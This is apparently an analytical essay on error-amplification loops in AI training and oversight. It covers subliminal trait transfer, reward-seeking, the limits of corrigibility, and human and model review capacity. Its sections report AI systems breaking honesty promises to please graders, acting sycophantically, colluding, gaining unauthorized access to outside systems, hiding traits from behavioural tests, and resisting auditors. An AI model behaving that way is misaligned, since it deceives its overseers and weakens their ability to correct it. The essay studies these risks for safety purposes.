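### Subliminal learning

A developer who knows that a model has an unwanted trait can filter the model's output before training on it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass through such a filter in unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) largely repeats their procedure. A teacher model receives a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to love cats, and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards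 every output that contains anything except numbers and separators. Another copy of the same model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B they found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning steps instead of numbers. Nief and colleagues got preferences for more animals to transfer by changing the training settings. Before this training, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student of a wolf-loving teacher named them in up to 50.4% when trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt, and in up to 97.9% when trained and tested with a prompt that introduced the model as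 ChatGPT.

The numbers have to come from a teacher with the trait. In a control experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, and the students' internal activations barely shifted towards the animal. Blank and colleagues explain that the prompt of a teacher with a preference shifts its activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires nearly the same shift, and with it the preference. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

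This also explains why the teacher and student usually need to share a base model. Different models represent the same concept along different directions, so a shift that helps one model predict its own numbers may be useless to another. Cloud and colleagues proved that when the two models share a starting point, a small enough step of imitation on any data can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective.

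The effect has so far been fragile in open models. It appears with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked at an intermediate add-on size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. The student that named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under Qwen's default system prompt did so in only 12.9% without a system prompt. If this holds for larger models, number-like traces should matter little in pretraining, which trains every parameter. They should also matter less when a developer starts from a newly pretrained base than when several versions descend from the same one.

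Preference data can pass on a trait even when the teacher and student don't share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses an existing dataset of answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The method selects pairs for which an instruction to be sycophantic, for example, makes a teacher model favour the preferred answer more strongly. Training on the selected pairs made several different student models more sycophantic than training on a random subset did. The teacher wrote none of the answers, so the trait was passed on only through the selection of pairs.

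A trait generally weakens when it passes from one model to the next. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) steered teachers by altering their activations, trained students only on benign data, and tested them on 100 harmful requests in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. The transfer ratio was 0.25 to 0.32 for Llama-2 under stronger steering, and at most 0.61 for Qwen2.5. At those rates, later training would have to amplify the trait between 1.6 and 4 times to restore its original strength.

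A test for the teacher's original trait can miss part of what the student model inherits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that traits transfer within clusters of similar ones, and that a student sometimes gains more of a related trait than of the teacher's trait. Suppose two related traits each transfer to themselves at 0.3 and to each other at 0.4. An equal deviation in both traits then keeps 0.7 of its size in the next generation, although a test of either trait's transfer to itself would suggest 0.3.

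### Traits followed over several generations

Few experiments follow a trait beyond the first student, and those few use small models or small datasets. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test of subliminal learning. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a chain of ten students from each. Every student was a fresh copy of the original model trained on filtered numbers generated by its predecessor. The researchers counted how many answers mentioned owls and measured how far each student's activations had moved in the teachers' direction.

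| Generation | Answers mentioning owls | Internal shift, relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 56% | 71–80% |
| 10 | 21% | 56–58% |

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first student, each generation up to the fifth kept on average 86% of its predecessor's rate of owl answers, and later generations kept on average 93%. The share of the internal shift that each generation kept rose from 95.5% to 98.5%. So the gain stayed below one but moved closer to it. If the early internal rate had continued, less than 1% of the teacher's shift would remain at generation 100. Vo and colleagues' fitted curve predicts 45%, though this is a long extrapolation from ten generations.

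A behavioural test could also have missed the trait. Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, yet their activations were still shifted on every test question. Adding that shift to an untreated model, also without the prompt, made it mention owls in 19% of its answers.

These three chains may overstate how persistent such traits are. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because an unusually large share of the teacher's output passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A chain from a teacher with very little surviving output passed on nothing.

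In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a mystical tone they call bliss. The training data could show the trait openly. When each generation started from the original model and was trained to imitate its predecessor's answers, traits mostly faded or stayed level. With enough data, bliss persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. The exceptions were erratic. For example, superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples but almost disappeared when it was trained on 26, and the growth never recurred in ten repeats with new random seeds. When traits did grow under imitation, the text usually deteriorated, in one case into strings of lucky emojis.

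Preference training, by contrast, made the traits grow across many settings, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers stayed fairly coherent. In each round, Roe and colleagues continued from the latest model and trained it to prefer its own answers over the original model's. The growth mostly vanished when every round restarted from the original model. Imitation at best reproduces the last model, but this comparison rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original, and it pushes in the same direction every round. The KL penalty used the latest model as its reference, so it could slow the drift but couldn't limit how far the model moved from the original over many rounds.

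This represents a company that keeps updating one model on feedback from users who always prefer the newest version. Real users may stop preferring a trait once it irritates them, which would be a form of saturation.

Researchers have also tracked biases that nobody planted. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measures a gender gap in how well models infer people's professions from their biographies. The gap generally widened over rounds of training on synthetic text, and did so before the models' general knowledge fell significantly. It stayed roughly level when the models were trained on human text. Other biases shrank. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), the share of politically neutral posts rose in chains of models trained on political tweets. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports that toxicity fell when the model generated text by searching for its most probable continuations,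 because that text was less toxic than the dataset. The direction of drift depends on what the generation method favours, so a loop can strengthen or remove a harmful trait.

### Grades, training tasks and public text

A model that grades its own answers can amplify traits nobody intended to select. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on questions mostly about itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Sixty runs from the same starting model all ended up somewhat different. Some claimed human-like feelings, one style resembled a party loyalist's, and others praised their own answers as deserving full marks. Before this training, the model had always denied being conscious. Some later claims of consciousness mean little, because many of the trained models answered yes to any question.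 Still, the range of outcomes suggests that self-grading magnified small random differences, which makes the resulting trait hard to predict from the starting model.

Researchers have paid less attention to training tasks as a route for traits. The self-play experiments with R-Zero and R-Quest measured whether model-written questions were valid and how they affected mathematics scores, but not how they affected the solver's character. Tasks can change a model's character. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that uses reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage truthfulness, willingness to accept correction and similar traits. A 20-billion-parameter model improved on unfamiliar subjects and on separate alignment tests, while two other models improved much less. People chose the traits in both the original experiment and the repeat.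 A model that designs tasks might favour traits of its own, but neither experiment measured how strongly those would carry over.

For public text, the nearest evidence on repeated generations also comes from Roe and colleagues, who had models write free-form documents and trained the next generation on them. Traits grew in 12 of 270 runs. The runs used far less data than pretraining does and trained each new model on those documents alone. On the web, human text and other models' output would dilute any one model's traits. A single model's documents therefore seem unlikely to sustain a trait through volume alone, unless later training favours that trait.

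### Agents that learn from their own experience

A model can also drift after training ends. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, which are models that choose their own actions over several steps and keep a record of what happened. The record becomes part of the prompt for the next decision, while the model's parameters stay the same.

In one experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone or by paying more to use a coding tool. The researchers first gave it zero to five easy problems, for which it rarely needed the tool, then tested it on hard ones. Some versions of the agent had already been trained to use the tool, either with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, or with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

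| Model | Tool use at the start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Both trained versions started out more accurate than the original and ended up slightly less accurate. Han and colleagues describe this as a drift towards self-interest, but the payoffs suggest a more ordinary explanation. If the tool raised the chance of a correct answer on a hard problem by ten percentage points, it was worth its extra cost, and the agents were overgeneralizing from easy problems at their own expense.

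The second experiment comes closer to a tipping point. Eight agents decided at the same time whether to collude, and all could see the results of earlier rounds. Collusion paid off only if enough of them joined in. In the researchers' example, successful colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2, failed colluders by 0.8, and agents that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding then pays on average if the chance of success is above one half. If the agents decide independently, that requires each of them to collude with at least this probability:

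| Colluders needed for success | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 9% |
| 4 of 8 | 36% |
| 6 of 8 | 64% |
| 8 of 8 | 91% |

When the collusion rate is above the break-even point, success encourages more collusion, and when it is below, failure discourages it. With four colluders needed, the untrained agents colluded 76.8% of the time. DPO lowered this to 57.1% and GRPO to 35.7%, which is about the break-even rate and leaves almost no margin. Collusion rebounded in later rounds when two or four agents were enough, but when success required six or eight, early failures deterred it. The same alignment training can therefore be enough in one environment and too weak in another.

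Clearing the record would undo this kind of drift, because the drift never reaches the model's parameters. It can pass to the next model, though, if developers train that model on the agents' successful histories.

### How reinforcement learning spreads a trait

Within a training run, a trait can spread without earning any reward itself, as long as it tends to appear in answers that do. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact equation for this. It turns out to be the one George Price published in 1970 for natural selection:

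change in T = Cov(w, s) + E(w × Δs)

T is the average level of the trait, and s is how strongly a particular answer shows it. The weight w is the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive if training favours answers that show more of the trait. The last term averages any change in an answer's score, Δs. It is zero for traits that a reader can judge from the text, such as flattery, because the same answer gets the same score whichever model wrote it.

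If an answer either has the trait or doesn't, the equation gives

growth rate per step = (1 − T) × (average w with the trait − average w without it)

A trait's growth rate depends on how much more weight training gives to answers with the trait than to answers without it, and the rate falls as the trait becomes more common. If the difference in weights stays at 0.05, a trait present in 1% of answers reaches half of them in about 94 steps. Training can't spread a trait that never appears in the answers, even if the trait would be useful.

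Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt mentioned another person's suggested answer. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Only correct answers earned reward, but agreeing with the suggestion was often an easy way to be correct. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation closely tracked the growth in sycophancy.

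Copying a suggestion helps only if the suggestion is right more often than the model's own answer. A model that is 95% accurate has little to gain from suggestions that are right 75% of the time. More capable models may therefore copy suggestions less on easy tasks but still face the same pressure to copy on tasks at the edge of their ability.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines more broadly which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses those pressures as measurable quantities, and the researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, with total compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to work out what the grader wants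 and then doing it.

A simple calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts in 1% of answers there, and reasoning about the grader starts in one answer per million everywhere. Each training step that rewards them raises the odds of the trick by about 2% and the odds of grader-reasoning by about 1%. After 2,000 steps in a single environment, the trick is far more common. If the same 2,000 steps are divided among ten environments, each trick grows for only 200 steps, but grader-reasoning grows for all 2,000 and ends up in over 99% of answers. Grader-reasoning overtakes the tricks at about four environments.

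This assumes that training in one environment strengthens grader-reasoning in all the others, and that the growth rates stay constant. *Physics of RL*, which uses a different toy model, also finds that greater variety can make up for a lower starting probability. In that model, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on log-log axes.

A trait's starting level also matters. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which the traits a model has before reinforcement learning shape what the training then amplifies. A weakly inherited trait could therefore become important. A transfer of 0.3 leaves a trait well below its old level but perhaps far above its level in a fresh model, which would give training more of it to amplify.

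### Reward-seeking

A model that aims to please its grader is hard to tell apart from one that aims to do the task properly, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents implying that graders reward one behaviour while the company's leaders prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows how much the model's behaviour depends on what it believes graders reward.

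The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that left out safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor it would be honest but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said graders reward completion | Broke it when documents said graders reward honesty | Difference |
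|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during the run, while choices between two other authorities changed comparatively little. As a side effect, fine-tuning on either set of documents reduced promise-breaking in the earlier version, probably because both sets made honesty more prominent. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate.

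The effect may depend on the training recipe. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and found no such increase. One replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence that this kind of training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been explicitly trained to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training on reward hacking led to misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. In this way, a flaw in one grader can become a general trait, which has many more chances to reach the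 next model. Telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable reduces the spread, because cheating then no longer goes against its instructions, but doesn't fully prevent it.

The o3 experiment is also relevant to the public-text route. The late version's behaviour changed drastically after a special round of fine-tuning on a concentrated set of documents about what graders reward. Similar documents scattered across the web should have a weaker effect. But if reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to such claims, public descriptions of how companies grade their models could have a larger effect on later generations.

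### The case for self-correction

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that the loop could damp errors if the models in it are corrigible, meaning they help their overseers correct them. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his reasoning. An agent normally prefers successors that share its own preferences, so a distorted version of the overseer's wishes would persist or drift further. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even if its own don't match them perfectly. Christiano calls the result a broad basin of attraction, in which a model that starts close enough to corrigibility would tend to move closer.

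An agent that copies its own values passes on every distortion at a loop gain of one. If a corrigible agent helps remove a share c of the distortion in each generation, the gain falls to 1 − c. At c = 0.3, with a new error of u in each generation, the distortion levels off at about 3.3u, so partial correction is enough to limit the distortion as long as it continues.

The argument assumes that training preserves corrigibility. Suppose c, the fraction of a distortion corrected in each generation, starts at 0.3 and shrinks by a tenth every generation. The first distortion would then never fall below about 4% of its original size, and new errors would build up without limit. Reward-seeking could erode corrigibility in this way, because a reward-seeking model cooperates with correction only where it expects the grader to reward cooperation.

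Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects to the metaphor. He says the basin is an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, work out what is wrong and design a fix. In his account, corrigibility matters because an uncorrigible agent would have reasons to interfere with this process. On this reading, the model's cooperation allows engineers to correct it, but they still have to find and fix the faults. If they can't detect or understand a fault, c is zero for that fault, however cooperative the model is. A defender of the metaphor can accept this and reply that a capable, cooperative model would help find faults, which raises c above what people could manage alone.

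A second difficulty is that the reference, the overseer's wishes, can itself change. A model might explain its views so persuasively that the overseer adopts a mistaken one. If corrigibility means deferring to the overseer's current wishes, nothing then corrects the mistake. Christiano answers that people would say in advance that they don't want an AI to change their values without their knowledge, and a corrigible model would respect that. This rules out deliberate manipulation, but it helps less against a model that shifts the overseer's views as a side effect of answering honest questions clearly.

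Critics also doubt that the basin is broad. A model can go wrong in many ways, and a loop is stable only if it damps all of them. A gain of 1.1 in one direction eventually outweighs strong damping in every other. Defenders reply that the directions aren't independent and that training tends to move a model along relatively few of them, so stability may be less unlikely than it looks. The experiments with Qwen and o3 only partly test this claim. They show traits fading under repeated imitation from a fresh start, but they don't show a model recognizing its own distortion and helping to remove it from a successor.

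### Does capability favour growth or correction?

The evidence is better for one component of self-correction, finding faults in other models. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with planted hidden behaviours. It came to match the larger Claude Opus 4.6, scoring 72.7 for audit quality against Opus's 68.0, so specific training can make up for a difference in general capability. The first two reward schemes failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations worked better, and adding harmless models to the training kept false alarms low.

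Checks on data are improving too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes SALVE, a method that searches for a system prompt that makes a training dataset easier to predict. On the data selected for sycophancy or misalignment, the prompts it found revealed the hidden trait. On random data, it almost always returned generic prompts. This method could catch a trait before the next model trains on the data, even if no single example looks suspicious.

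Some faults are also harder to find in more capable models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, GPT-5.5 treated a choice between the user's and the grader's preferences as a test and submitted the code the user would want. A more capable reward-seeker should be better at recognizing such tests, so its good results would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Rosu and Wang also cite a benchmark on which production auditing systems largely failed against models trained to resist them.

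On present evidence, greater capability seems more likely to strengthen amplification than correction if developers reach it through longer and more varied reinforcement learning. That training amplifies any trait that helps earn reward, noticed or not, and a model gains more from anticipating its grader when it is skilled enough to do so. Better auditing removes only the traits that auditors detect and developers act on. The Olmo result and the success of training for beneficial traits suggest that the balance between amplification and correction depends heavily on the training recipe. Restarting from a clean base also still damps traits effectively at any level of capability, provided that the new model's data and grades don't bring the old trait back.

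## Human review: how much it damps as AI output grows

Developers can carry faults in the training code, tasks or graders from one model to the next, even when they restart from a clean base model. The main protection against these faults is for people to review the work before the company relies on it. Review damps an error loop more when people read more of the work and recognize a larger share of the faults in what they read.

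Let a be the amplification without review, meaning the number of faults in the next generation's work that each present fault leads to. Let q be the share of output that people review, and c the chance that a review catches a fault. Then

gain = a(1 − qc)

As an illustration, suppose the gain is a = 1.5 without review, people read a fraction q = 0.8 of the output, and they remove a fraction c = 0.7 of the faults in what they read. Review then removes 56% of all the faults and lowers the gain to 0.66. If output grows eightfold while the same people read the same amount, q falls to 0.1 and the gain rises to about 1.4. The gain passes 1, the point at which faults start to grow from one round to the next, before output has doubled.

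| Output, relative to the start | Share reviewed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 53% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 8 | 10% | 1.40 |

The gain reaches one when q falls to about 0.48, which happens after output grows by only 68%. Even without review, the gain cannot exceed a. If a were 0.9, the loop would be stable with no reviewers, and the eightfold growth in output would raise the gain from 0.40 to 0.84. A constant new error of u per generation would then level off at 6.1u instead of 1.7u. Review capacity therefore decides stability only for faults that would grow if nobody checked, such as the traits that Roe and colleagues saw growing under repeated preference training.

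Reviewers could also keep reading 80% of the output and spend an eighth of the time on each piece. If the chance of missing a fault falls exponentially with reading time, c drops from 0.7 to 0.14 and the gain is 1.33. Under that assumption, skimming 80% of the output lowers the gain more than reading a tenth of it carefully, but not enough to bring it back below one.

The formula underestimates how well review removes common faults. It assumes each fault must be found and removed separately, but developers who notice a general habit once can correct it everywhere. Suppose a habit appears in 1% of answers and a reviewer recognizes it 70% of the time. Reading 300 answers gives an 88% chance of noticing it at least once, whether the model wrote a thousand answers or a billion. For a fault in one answer per 100,000, the chance is 0.2%. Growing output therefore mainly weakens review against rare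 faults and one-off faults, and bugs in code are often both.

### How far output has outgrown review

The best figures on output are for code. The eightfold rise in merged code per engineer at Anthropic probably overstates the load on reviewers, since some lines need far less attention than others. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* counts pull requests, the packages of changes that engineers submit for review, and reports a 67% rise per engineer per day. The two figures may cover different periods. In the illustrative loop, a 67% rise leaves the gain just below one, while an eightfold rise takes it to 1.4, so whether the loop damps or amplifies depends on which measure is used.

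Only the code that models write can carry a model's fault forward, and its share is also hard to measure. Anthropic puts it at more than 80% of merged code in May 2026. An earlier post, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, disputed the chief executive's figure of 90% and estimated about 50% of merged lines. Much of the disagreement was over whether to count scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Those scripts can matter to an error loop because they can prepare training data or score an experiment, and they may get less review than production code.

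The analytics company Faros AI compared more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and those pull requests spent 91% longer in review. Bugs per developer rose by only 9%, so the typical change may have had fewer bugs. However, time in review includes waiting, so it is a poor measure of how carefully anyone read the changes.

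Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck. This is good news in one way, because it means code still has to wait for review. While every change must pass a reviewer, q stays high, though development is slower. The fall to q = 0.1 would happen if the company approved whatever its reviewers had no time to check. The company could easily slide into this without deciding to, if reviewers spent less time on each change before approving it.

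Anthropic's staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, but it is hard to tell from the available data whether the work has improved or the checking has weakened. According to Anthropic, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. But a session counts as successful only if the user didn't have to correct it, as judged by a Claude model. The measured success rate would therefore also rise if engineers grew more trusting and stopped noticing some mistakes. In the illustrative loop with q at 0.8, the gain rises above one when c falls below 0.42.

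Some AI work needs little reading because its results are easy to measure. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. Reading each fix for 15 minutes would take one engineer five weeks, but the error count shows whether the fixes worked. It doesn't show whether they broke something else, and there is no similar count for a subtle bias in training data.

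### Models reviewing models

The obvious way to restore capacity is to have models review the output. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

In the loop with eight times the output, people remove 7% of the faults. Adding a model that reads everything and catches a third of the remaining faults lowers the gain from 1.40 to 0.93, but a third is only slightly above the break-even catch rate of 28%. The one-third rate is also for bugs that Anthropic's engineers had missed in their own code. Claude may catch a smaller share in code that Claude wrote, because whatever led the author to make a mistake can also lead the reviewer to miss it. If it caught only a fifth, the gain would be 1.12.

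Adding a second model reviewer with the same catch rate lowers the gain from 0.93 to 0.62 if the two miss different faults. If they miss the same ones, the gain stays at 0.93.

Measurements suggest that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so models choosing among the three wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. A company that buys its reviewer model from a competitor therefore gets less independence than it might expect, and perhaps less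 with each generation of models.

Model judges also tend to favour output like their own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model was at recognizing its own summaries, the more it preferred them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also scored models similar to themselves too generously. The self-grading experiments of Song and colleagues showed that, in a loop, this bias can lead a smaller model to give more and more of the wrong answers that its larger judge accepts.

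A model judge's bias toward related models doesn't invalidate every comparison. Anthropic had one Claude model judge whether other Claude models or human researchers had suggested the better next step in 129 research sessions that had gone off course. The best model won 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time, so the judge wasn't simply favoring Claude models. The judge also had outside information that a judge of unfinished work lacks, because it could see how each session had turned out.

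Blind spots that model reviewers share matter more over several generations than in a single one. Suppose that two independent model reviewers can both see 95 of 100 faults and neither can see the other five. The visible faults are multiplied by 0.62 each generation, while the invisible ones, which only the overstretched human reviewers can catch, are multiplied by 1.40. The total falls to 33 after four generations, then rises, passing 100 in the ninth. For the first four generations, the new reviewers would appear to be working. Human reviewers would do more good by looking for the faults that models miss than by reading a random tenth of everything, but they would have to find out what kinds of faults those are.

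Even so, models can review more material than people ever could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. A simple scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. One person spending a minute on each would have needed more than 75 working years. The search found no further cases as serious as the four already known.

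An earlier search by AI agents had missed the fourth of those cases because it left out a set of transcripts it should have included. Anthropic found the set while gathering material for an outside review by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The failure here was in q, the share examined.

### When the correction comes late

That fourth incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic identified it in August, when at least two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, were in use. If a fault grows by half in each generation, a delay of two generations makes it 2.25 times as large, and developers then have to look for it in three models. There is no evidence that this behaviour passed from one model to the next, but the delay was long enough for a fault to spread that way.

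OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a better-documented and much faster case. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes also weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update therefore raised amplification and lowered damping at once, and tests of one change at a time could easily miss the combined effect.

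The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was human review, but like the training, it relied on whether users liked the answers, so whatever the new reward had encouraged tended to pass. The expert testers were more independent, but their warning didn't change the outcome. So c in the formula has to include the chance that somebody acts on what a reviewer notices.

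| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 | The problem is clear, and OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

Full correction took about five days from the first release. GPT-4o had received five major updates in roughly a year, so the correction arrived well within one generation. The correction was quick because the fault was common enough for many users to notice and the previous version was still available. A rare fault, or one that users enjoyed, would have lasted longer. Restoring an old model also does not remove ratings or text that the faulty one has already produced, so developers would have to keep those out of later training separately.

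### Reviews that stopped a model

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even based on qualitative judgements. Until then it had mostly used its measurements of deception to track overall progress.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model on such grounds. GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that it was also less honest about which actions it had taken and more prone to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

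This is good evidence that review can override a commercial incentive. It is also evidence that training can produce a model that is more capable but less honest than the one before, so review had a real deviation to stop. The case is weaker evidence about faults that the tests don't measure. If 20% of candidate models have some serious fault and the tests catch 70% of those, 7% of the models that pass still have it. If the tests can't detect the fault, the figure stays at 20%, however many models the company rejects for other reasons.

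Not releasing a model doesn't take it out of the loop either, because its developer can still use it internally to write code, produce data and grade answers for its successor. Checks before internal use and during training therefore matter more for the loop gain than checks before release, and OpenAI added some of these earlier checks in 2026. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, and held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August while it tightened safety and security requirements. In early August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was also pausing internal activities that fell short of stricter security rules. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a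 model before anyone uses it internally.

Anthropic also reviews models before internal use. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers that process, reviews of code changes, and Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If they do, c would be lower for every test at once, whoever reads the results.

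In October, METR researchers reviewed that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought Anthropic was most likely right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

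The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. They judged the chance of a catastrophe, not the loop gain. That risk would be low even if faults were growing from model to model, as long as each model was still too weak to do great harm with them.

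The shelved model and the paused training show that companies sometimes act on what their reviews find. METR's judgement seems to be better evidence of how much the reviews would miss, since a list of successful interventions can't include faults that nobody noticed. The judgement also implies that the low risk is temporary. If the models' limited capability is the main protection, review has to improve at least as fast as the models do, and the rise in output makes that harder.

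How soon this might matter is uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which drew on much more non-public information, agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for such research.

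## The research loop: does better AI speed up AI research enough to sustain itself?

A more capable model can help researchers find better training methods, which they then use to train the next model. Each discovery speeds up later research but also leaves fewer easy discoveries to make. Whether the loop can keep accelerating without more people or computing power depends on which effect is larger.

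### Elasticities around the loop

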